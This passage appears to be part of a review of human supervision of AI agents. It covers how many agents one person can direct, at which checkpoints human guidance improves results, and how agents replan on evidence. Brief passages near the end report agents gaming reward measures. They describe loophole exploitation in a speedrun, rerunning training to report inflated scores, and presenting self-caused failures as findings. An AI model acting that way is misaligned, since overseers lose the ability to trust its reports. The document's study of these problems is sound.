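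Making the robots faster helped much less. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average number of active robots fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so together they covered barely more ground. Robots that bounced off obstacles covered less than twice as much ground at five times the speed. A faster AI model similarly gains little if it does one short step and then waits for a person.

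The formula probably overestimates how many agents a person can manage. Olsen and Wood point out that interaction time includes working out which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, and both take longer with more robots. People also stepped in before the robots got stuck, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. If five agents each need ten minutes of attention in every 55, the person is busy 91% of the time, so agents that finish at irregular times will often have to wait.

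Current agents can work long enough to make this worthwhile. In a preliminary test, *AgentTime* (2026) gave agents one instruction each to rebuild an existing program and left them to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5. If each review took ten minutes, the fan-out would be 9.5 for Claude and about 2.8 for GPT-5.5. But Claude's programs passed only slightly more of the tests (65% versus 61%), so its higher fan-out mostly reflects how much longer it took. If a person needed an hour to understand each Claude run, they could direct only about 2.4 at once.

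Developers tend to run a small number of agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly used several at once, and eight of them usually ran three. These developers mostly started another agent to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting. The researchers then gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without a tool for planning the work and tracking the agents. With the tool, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

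Working on several tasks in parallel makes up for time spent waiting only if the tasks can run unattended, and it does not make any single task finish sooner. If the programmer has to find the invoice fault before tonight's bills go out, two more agents working on unrelated features don't help, and they may cause a delay if the agent that has just read the logs has to wait while the programmer deals with them. Several agents could instead test different explanations of the same fault, which saves time in the same way as running tests in a few large rounds, provided the right explanation is among them.

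### When the work itself is slow

A person can choose every next experiment and easily keep up when each one takes many hours. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran roughly 100 experiments in ten weeks, an average of about one every 17 hours. If a person had spent ten minutes reviewing each result, the reviews would have taken about 1% of the project's time. For longer experiments, the share would be even smaller.

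That assumes someone is there when each result arrives. If results arrive at random times and the person reads them only between nine and five on weekdays, the average wait is about 15 hours, mostly because of weekends. A hundred such waits would add about nine weeks to the ten-week project. A team could avoid much of this delay by timing long experiments to finish in the morning or by leaving instructions for what to do after each result it can foresee.

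Some commercial work is slow for other reasons. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It might collect quotes, wait two days for a manager to approve the price, and then wait three weeks for delivery. The agent's steps are short, so making them faster would hardly affect when the parts arrive. Even the two-day wait for the manager is less than a tenth of the total.

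### How people direct coding agents now

Most coding work moves much faster than that. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Among the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. In both studies, a typical turn ended before a person could have finished a two-minute review.

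But even a short turn can contain several steps. As described earlier, Claude takes about ten actions per prompt, and people make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. The number of actions rises with the user's expertise at the task, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. Even when users make more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude still takes about eight actions per prompt. *TraceDance* (2026) reports similar figures for another set of Claude Code sessions, which averaged 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 messages written by people. It also reports that software wrote a quarter of the messages labelled as coming from the user, so counting them all would exaggerate how often people step in.

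People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this rises to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests this is because they watch for trouble instead of approving each action in advance, which is a human form of triggered replanning. They don't have to decide every step, but someone watching one agent closely can't do much else. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

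People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Only 5% were to change the requirements, but people can also change the goal in their next message, which doesn't count as an interruption.

Interruptions are a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. Their data set has about nine tool calls per prompt. If each call were equally likely to cause a correction, the chance would be about 7% per call, which lies between the first two rows of the table. The true chance of a result invalidating the plan is probably lower, since many corrections are minor.

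Ideally, an agent would ask for help whenever it needed it, so nobody would have to watch it. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns. The two studies cover different users and may define a request for clarification differently. Neither shows whether Claude Code asks at the right moments.

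### Why usage data cannot settle the question

Nobody in these studies had to choose every next step. Approving each command is different, because the agent has already chosen the command and the person can only accept or refuse it. To test whether a person choosing every step can keep up, researchers would need to give people the same tasks and the same model, then randomly assign some of them to set each step while an agent replanned by itself for the others.

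Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what effect supervision has. People probably supervise more closely when a task is going badly, which would make close supervision look harmful. Anthropic found evidence of success, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. The more expert users also got more actions from each prompt. But that doesn't show novices would do better if they let Claude work longer, because experts may give clearer instructions.

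The recorded delays could also overstate or understate how long a person would take. Most of these developers had little reason to reply quickly, and a team organised around short reviews might have a median delay well below 1.4 minutes. But someone who had to read a result every minute for a whole day would probably get slower and start to miss things.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models improved over those months, so they may have needed less help. The figures do not show what would have happened if the staff had kept intervening as often.

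## At which points does a person's judgement improve the result?

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven ways of involving a person in one automated research system, from no involvement to approval of every stage. Intervening at six chosen stages produced the best papers. The experiment was small, used scripted advice instead of live people, and tested a system the researchers had built themselves.

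### One research pipeline, seven modes

AutoResearchClaw turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. It searches the literature, and then three AI agents debate hypotheses. One proposes bold ideas, one checks whether they are feasible, and one looks for weaknesses. The system designs an experiment, writes the code and runs it. After a second debate, on the results, it decides whether to write them up, adjust the experiment or choose new hypotheses. Finally, it drafts and revises the paper and checks the citations.

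The system can therefore replan by itself in every mode. The modes differ in the points at which a script standing in for a human expert also guides it. Liu and colleagues ran each mode once on the same ten machine learning topics, for 70 runs in all. Each finished paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptable.

| Mode | Where guidance arrives | Valid papers, out of 10 topics | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers |
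|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-Auto** | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| **Gate-Only** | Literature, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| **Pre-Experiment** | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| **Post-Experiment** | Analysis of results, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| **CoPilot** | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, draft, final check | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
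| **Thorough** | Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| **Step-by-Step** | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of CoPilot's papers were acceptable, compared with 50% for Step-by-Step, but those percentages leave out topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers and Step-by-Step produced five, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores differ more clearly. On topics where both modes produced a paper, CoPilot scored an average of 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step and 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto.

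Luck plays a large part in runs like these, because one bad hypothesis or failed repair can spoil everything after it. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic version three times on each topic and kept the best paper. The average score rose to 5.62, higher than for any single-run mode except CoPilot, although only three of the ten papers were acceptable. Keeping the best of three gives the automatic version an advantage over single runs, but three runs at $3 to $15 each may also cost less than an expert's time.

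Guidance helped much less in a test that stopped before the paper-writing stages. On 25 topics, two AI reviewers scored the code, whether it ran properly, and the analysis of the results. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.596 for Full-Auto, and about four-fifths of that gain came from better analysis.

### Before or after the experiment?

Guidance only before or only after the experiment helped little. Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each produced three acceptable papers, compared with two for Full-Auto. CoPilot, which includes guidance both before and after the experiment, produced seven.

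Early guidance helped mainly by making the experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut the planned combinations of conditions from 240 to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But the system could still claim too much in the paper. Late guidance kept the claims in line with the measurements and led to some of the best individual papers. However, it couldn't make up for evidence the experiments had failed to produce, and four of the ten topics ended without a valid paper. Early guidance led to more valid papers, but those from late guidance were better, so neither was clearly more important.

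One topic shows what good guidance can add. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will handle new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods produced identical results, with zero error and zero variation. An automatic check flagged this, but the run continued. The resulting paper passed a check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements, and it scored 4.

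In CoPilot mode, the guidance told the system to make sure that the methods gave different results, that the experiment fitted the time limit, and that the paper claimed only what the logs supported. The system compared nine methods, found differences between them and wrote a paper that scored 8.

As with the invoice bug, every step succeeded and the work was still useless. Here, though, the system had already detected the problem. A rule that stopped the run whenever every condition gave the same result would have done part of the expert's job. Such specific advice is also much easier to write after seeing the flaw than before. The scores of 4 and 8 came from the pipeline's own final check, where CoPilot also receives guidance, so outside reviewers might have seen a smaller difference.

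### Why didn't approving every stage help more?

Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's stages, and Liu and colleagues report that each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have received all of CoPilot's planned advice plus 17 more interventions, mostly plain approvals. Liu and colleagues argue that these approvals added noise but no information.

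It is hard to see how an approval that changes nothing could lower a paper's score by two points. Chance may explain some of the gap. CoPilot may also have received help beyond its six planned stages, because it could pause for guidance whenever the system's confidence was low. The table of results lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. If the larger numbers are right, CoPilot had 13 interventions beyond the planned six.

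Fatigue, the most familiar explanation, doesn't apply here. A person asked to approve 23 stages in a row may get tired and stop reading, but these approvals came from a script. Using a script also ruled out misunderstood results and careless advice, so all the modes with guidance probably did better than they would have with live people. The experiment gives some reason to think that extra approvals add little, but only weak evidence that they do harm.

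In CoPilot, the most successful mode, the script advised on what the results meant but normally left the replanning to the system, which decided at the next stage whether to continue, adjust the experiment or start again. Step-by-Step also required approval of that decision, with no visible benefit.

### What do people contribute when work stalls?

Records from real projects can show what people do, but not what would have happened without them. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, studied the development of their own AI model, in which people used AI agents for almost every task. They asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task and how work had resumed. The answers cover 588 difficulties.

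| How work resumed | Share of difficulties |
|---|---|
| **A person added context or clarified the requirements** | 35.2% |
| **A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method** | 34.7% |
| **The agent recovered by itself** | 23.0% |
| **A person edited part of the work** | 3.2% |
| **A person took over** | 0.7% |
| **Nobody resolved it** | 1.0% |

The remaining cases, about 2%, mostly involved a person arranging resources. In total, people helped to resolve 76% of the difficulties, but rarely by doing the work themselves. Likewise, when an agent's output needed substantial changes, the agent made them after human feedback in about three-quarters of cases.

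These figures probably overstate how often agents need people. The participants described their own contributions from memory, and people are more likely to remember a problem they solved than one an agent fixed while they were doing something else. A person who stepped in after five minutes also can't know whether the agent would have soon recovered without help.

*Atria Dawn* reports that people gave agents information about 18 times as often as they did any of the work themselves. The records class every diagnosis and change of method as information, so this figure doesn't separate telling an agent something ("the test data are out of date") from making a decision for it ("use a different test").

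OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also suggests that people are often involved in long tasks. It covers tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave to agents, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The count does not distinguish vital corrections from minor preferences, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

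A second report, in November, measured how often agents finished tasks without any intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks with help. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so better agents may not account for the whole improvement.

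The type of work seems to matter more than its length. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. This may be partly because someone monitoring a run can often list the signs of trouble in advance. A company that reviewed all its long tasks equally would devote a lot of attention to work that agents already do well.

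Academic scientists also seem to concentrate their attention on requests that require more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when a request required more expertise. A scientist's knowledge should be most useful on those requests, though a follow-up doesn't prove that the answer got better.

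Where people are most useful may also be shifting. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas the researchers sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

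### How many failures before asking for help?

If nobody knows in advance where a task will go wrong, the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in Minecraft with ten experienced players as the experts. If the agent took too long over a step, that counted as a failure and it tried to correct itself. After more than a set number of consecutive failures, it asked a player for advice.

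The researchers varied the limit on two tasks. When the agent had to make a wooden sword, it succeeded every time with limits of up to five failures. Making a stone pickaxe takes more steps, and the success rate fell sharply when the limit was above three. Wang and colleagues think that an agent left alone for too long on a complex task can get into a situation it can't escape.

Asking the player after a single failure kept them involved for nearly 30% of the total time on the pickaxe task, compared with about 10% when the limit was three failures. The main tests used a limit of three, but the right number depends on the task, and two tasks are too few to suggest a general rule.

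In the main tests, advice made little difference to easy tasks and a great deal to hard ones.

| Set-up | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Player's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 64% | 10% | None |
| **Player reads the agent's log and gives advice** | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| **A second AI model questions the player and writes a new plan** | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

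The second model saved time because the player could answer specific questions instead of working through a log. It also filled in details that players left out of their advice. The hard task took about 21 minutes on average, and the player was involved for only 6% of that time.

Much of what the players supplied was basic. The agent didn't know that it needed a pickaxe to mine stone, or that it should dig down to find stone instead of wandering on the surface. The researchers had removed its memory of earlier successes, and a current model would probably know both facts already. The size of the improvement is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, but the experiment shows how much one missing fact can matter.

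A failure count would have missed the invoice bug, as would any trigger that waits for a step to fail. AutoResearchClaw's CoPilot mode instead pauses when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, and adjusts the threshold based on how often the person has overruled the system at that stage. This could catch some problems earlier, but it can miss errors when the system is confident.

### When people accept or create a bad plan

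People don't always improve a plan when they have the chance. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues tested this with 248 participants and an AI agent that planned everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, and then carried them out in a simulation. Participants tended to trust plans that looked plausible but were wrong, and their changes sometimes made a plan worse. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary.

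A person's review may improve the result more once there are early results, because the reviewer can compare the plan with what actually happened. Before work starts, neither the planner nor the reviewer has seen any results, so the reviewer can only compare the plan with what they already know. If they know nothing relevant, they can only judge how sensible the plan sounds, and language models are good at writing plans that sound sensible.

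The agent used an older model, and newer ones probably write fewer bad plans. That could make reviewers more effective, because they would have fewer mistakes to look for, or less effective, because they would get used to approving everything and the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot. Claude Code's users don't approve everything, since they reject many of its plans, but nobody has shown how many of those rejections improved the result.

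The main reason to be careful with AutoResearchClaw's results is that its scripted expert gave relevant advice at the right stages, whereas the participants in He's study had to work out for themselves whether anything was wrong. Whether a person helps at a checkpoint depends on what they know and can see at that moment.

### Knowledge and control

People can give an agent *knowledge*, such as a fact about the customer or the likely cause of a fault, and they can *control* its work by choosing or approving the next step. These are easy to confuse, and a single message often does both. For example, "Check the logs, because the shop sometimes sends its file twice" contains an instruction and a useful fact.

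To measure the effect of a person's knowledge separately from the effect of their choices, an experiment would need four versions of the same task. The agent would work with or without the person's knowledge, and either the person or the agent would choose the next step. None of these studies included all four versions, but some come close to testing one part of the comparison.

The Minecraft experiment mostly tested the effect of players' knowledge. The players answered questions, the AI system wrote and carried out the new plan, and success on hard tasks rose from 10% to 82%. In AutoResearchClaw, Step-by-Step's extra approvals gave people more control but drew on almost none of their knowledge, and they brought no measurable gain. Participants in He's study had some control over the plan but often lacked the knowledge to use it well.

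On this evidence, most of the improvement in results comes from what people know. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by having a person answer the agent's questions and letting the agent replan, instead of having the person choose every step. This would also avoid many of the delays of regular reviews.

The company could also save some of that knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that agents needed similar diagnoses again in later tasks. The researcher remembered earlier failures, but what an agent learned from them stayed in that session or its records. AutoResearchClaw stores lessons from past runs, including human feedback, and supplies them to new ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this feature from the fully automatic version, the average score fell from 5.62 to 5.14. The difference is modest and, with three attempts per topic, may partly be luck.

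People can't write down everything they know before work starts, and they often don't realise that a fact matters until a result makes it relevant. A billing manager might not think to mention that the company has already sent three rounds of invoices, but would see the problem at once if told that the duplicates began in March. To draw on this kind of knowledge, either the person has to see the result or the agent has to know whom to ask.

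Human control can also stop rare but serious mistakes. These experiments weren't designed to measure that benefit, and average scores for research papers or Minecraft tasks reflect little of it. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The engineer might approve a hundred such repairs without improving any of them and still prevent serious damage by refusing the next, but only if they know enough to recognise that it is bad.

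In the Atria Dawn project, people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods. Most commonly, the AI proposed a method and a person selected it. These choices may have improved the model, but the records don't show how the agents' own choices would have turned out. People may also have kept the final say because they were responsible for the outcome, which is a reason for control even where it doesn't improve the result.

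## Do AI agents change course when the evidence says they should?

If agents mostly need people's knowledge, they could do the replanning themselves, provided they do it well. Replanning after each step gives an agent the chance to change course, but it may carry on despite a result that should have stopped it, or switch to a worse plan, for example by dropping a good idea after one weak test.

### How agents use evidence in science tasks

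Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). In four domains, such as simulating molecules, the agent had to carry out a known procedure correctly. In three others, it had to form hypotheses and test them. For example, it might have to identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating the liquid and running flame tests, with too little sample to waste on uninformative tests. The eighth domain, planning how to make a molecule, fell in between.

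The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since replaced. They chose each action after seeing the last result, so they could replan at every step. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on the most guided versions of some procedural tasks. But even the best set-up scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks, identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

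To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the written records, or traces, of a sample of runs. The model first marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, belief updates or commitments to a conclusion. It then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. It had to support every label with a quotation from the trace. In a check on 25 traces, the model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

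The researchers then searched the labelled traces for patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| **The agent never updated a belief** | 71% |
| **It gathered evidence and carried on without using it** | 68% |
| **It stated a hypothesis and never tested it** | 53% |
| **It revised a belief after evidence refuted it** | 26% |
| **It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis** | 7% |

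The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest (82%) in the procedural tasks and lowest (60%) in the hypothesis-driven ones. A result showing that a routine step worked often needs no response, so ignoring it may do no harm.

Similarly, the 26% is a share of all traces, including any where the first hypothesis was right and the agent had nothing to revise. To measure how often agents ignored a refutation, the researchers would have to look only at traces that contained one. The untested hypotheses are more worrying because they appeared in 63% of traces from the hypothesis-driven tasks, where testing is the main job.

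Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model will not fix these habits. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop) accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. Neither included a rule such as "predict each result and reconsider the plan if the prediction fails", so the 1.5% is weak evidence about whether such a rule would help.

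### A head start from a successful run

The researchers also tested whether agents would do better if they started from another agent's good work. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed runs. New agents then began partway through a saved run, with its actions, results and reasoning already in their history. Some received only the first one or two steps, and others received nearly the whole run.

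On the procedural tasks, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. But they did better at identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning how to make a molecule only when they received almost the entire solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models lack the reasoning these tasks require, but part of the explanation may be simpler. The first steps of a procedure can settle which method to use, and the rest then follows. When identifying ions, though, an agent would probably run the first few tests anyway, and the hard part comes later, when two different ions could explain the same result. A chemist might not gain much from being given the first two tests either.

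### Noticing without acting

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li tested newer models by changing the evidence. They used 18 multiple-choice biology questions, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell, that an agent could answer by analysing a data file. For each question, they made one version of the file without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. The agents ran on three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and two versions of GPT-5.6.

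With the original data, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. When the evidence was missing, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was not in the data, then chose it because it was "the only option left". When the evidence supported a different answer, the Claude agents gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The GPT agents behaved similarly.

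The agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew seems to have kept them from following it. The Claude models answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data at all. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, so that the agents could no longer rely on what they knew about each gene, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the Claude models, also followed reversed evidence more often than the other two, which suggests that knowing more can make a model less likely to follow evidence that contradicts what it knows.

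Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions did not offer "the data are insufficient" as an answer, and choosing the only remaining option is sensible in a test. After Zhang and Li added that answer, the Claude Code agents gave the original answer less than half as often in cases where the evidence was missing. A scientist might also distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, but should report those doubts. Most of the agents that stuck to the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

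Each agent saw only one version of the data, so the evidence never changed while the agent was working. The experiment shows how well evidence can override a model's prior assumptions, which is only part of replanning. That part could matter a great deal in the invoice case. Recent code changes are a common cause of faults, so an agent might assume the discount code is to blame and keep that assumption even after the logs show that a file arrived twice.

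### When the feedback is explicit

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) uses a simulated user to tell the agent what is wrong with its plan, so the agent does not have to interpret any evidence. The benchmark contains 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task in the main test has about 40 hidden restrictions, and the agent learns about a restriction only when its plan breaks it. For example, if the agent suggests ironing the suit, it may learn that there is no iron in the house, or that the user worries about tools that get very hot.

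To succeed, an agent had to produce a plan that broke no restrictions and passed a check by AI judges. The judges assessed whether the plan was safe, was physically plausible, used tools the household would have, and would accomplish the task. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Final plan broke no restrictions | Final plan also passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 89.6% | 67.8% |
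| **GPT-5-mini** | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 83.7% | 29.3% |

These agents usually changed course when told to, but often had no good alternative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten at avoiding restrictions, yet most of its plans failed. The models that succeeded most often also ran into more new restrictions per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at coming up with different plans instead of minor variations on one idea.

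Reminding agents of every restriction they had discovered helped them obey the restrictions but barely improved their overall success. Telling them why a plan had failed the quality check raised success by about ten percentage points, but the share of plans that broke no restrictions fell by 20 to 40 points, because agents fixed the latest reported problem and broke restrictions they had previously obeyed.

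### Newer models on open research questions

In research, nobody tells the agent which part of its plan is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

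The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their initial hypotheses resembled the original authors' hypotheses. They also caught some of their own mistakes. One agent found a statistical error behind a result that seemed to overturn its conclusion, and the other ran a comparison that disproved its paper's main claim.

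Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. One had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after abandoning those ideas. A separate AI reviewer in the set-up never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, yet the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw almost all the same problems.

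These agents changed course too easily at the start and too rarely later. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October summary of a test by the research group Epoch AI, describes other agents that also changed course too easily at the start. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

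Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, so they did not have to invent it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several negative results. In the biology questions, agents often trusted their memory when they should have followed the data. Fable 5.1, by contrast, would probably have done better to trust its memory, since the method was known to work and the negative results may have come from a mistake in the code. To replan well, an agent therefore needs to judge how much each result should count rather than follow a general tendency to change course or stay on it.

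GPT-6 Astra misjudged a result in a different way when Epoch tested agents on its own office work. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The biologists Dunbar studied, who first blamed the method for most of their surprising results, would probably have checked the output limit.

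On average, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates making basic charts.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Detailed findings about how Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 replans may therefore not hold for their successors.

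### Can many cheap attempts make up for poor replanning?

An agent that replans badly might still be useful if it is cheap to run. A company could set 50 agents to work on the same problem and keep the best result. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether an agent running GPT-5 could improve on existing methods in research tasks taken from published papers. The agent succeeded in one of 15 evaluations. If every attempt had that same chance of success, 44 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the agent could succeed at only one of the tasks, repeating the others would achieve nothing.

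Someone also has to recognise the successful attempts. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 attempts are good, and an automatic check passes all 20 but also passes 5% of the bad ones. The check passes 69 attempts, and 49 of them are bad. Sorting through those 69 may take a person longer than directing one agent well would have.

When scores are noisy, the best of many attempts may just be the luckiest. If a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In Epoch's test, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training and reported the inflated scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Running the winning method again and counting only the new score would remove most of this inflation.

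Making many attempts works best when a quick and reliable test can identify a success. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts on tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. Another such task is to train an image-recognition network to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable 5 beat the best known time by 7.6%, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the measure, so people had to regrade its work.

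Open-ended research has no such test. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study correctly kept rejecting the agents' two papers, but both were bad, so we don't know whether it would have accepted a good one.

The attempts also need to fail in different ways. When agents repeated the ion and molecular structure tasks, their success varied so much that the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts, so an agent that fails at such a task may well succeed on another try. In the biology questions, two runs of a Claude agent on the same original data gave the same answer 98% of the time. If a wrong answer comes from a strong prior in the model, 50 copies of the agent may all give it.

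### Would a person have replanned better?

A study that shows agents replan badly also needs a human comparison to show that a person would do better. These studies differ in what comparison they offer.

| Study | Human comparison |
|---|---|
| **Ríos-García and colleagues** | None for the tasks; experts checked the labels |
| **Zhang and Li** | None |
| **AdaPlanBench** | None for the tasks; people checked the AI judges |
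| **Kirgis and colleagues** | The original authors' papers |
| **Owen and Bye** | One successful published method |
| **Hong and colleagues** | The standard Epoch expects of its employees |

Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task as a human practitioner would, but they did not test any practitioners on the tasks. People can also cling to a hypothesis, as some students did in Dunbar's simulated genetics experiment. A person might also struggle to plan around 40 hidden restrictions on how to remove wrinkles from a suit.

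The other studies mostly compare agents with finished human work, which leaves out the dead ends. Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, while many researchers who try to invent one presumably fail. The human authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had spent months on their questions, compared with six days for the agents, and they knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing. These comparisons are good evidence that the agents could not match strong human research, but they do not show how much of the difference came from better replanning and how much from knowledge or time.

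A more direct test would give people and agents the same half-finished project just after a surprising result, with the same records and the same time to decide what to do next. The surprise should be a real discovery in some projects and a fault in the set-up in others. Otherwise, a participant who always changed course, or never did, could get a perfect score without weighing the evidence.

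## Who should decide when the goal itself changes?

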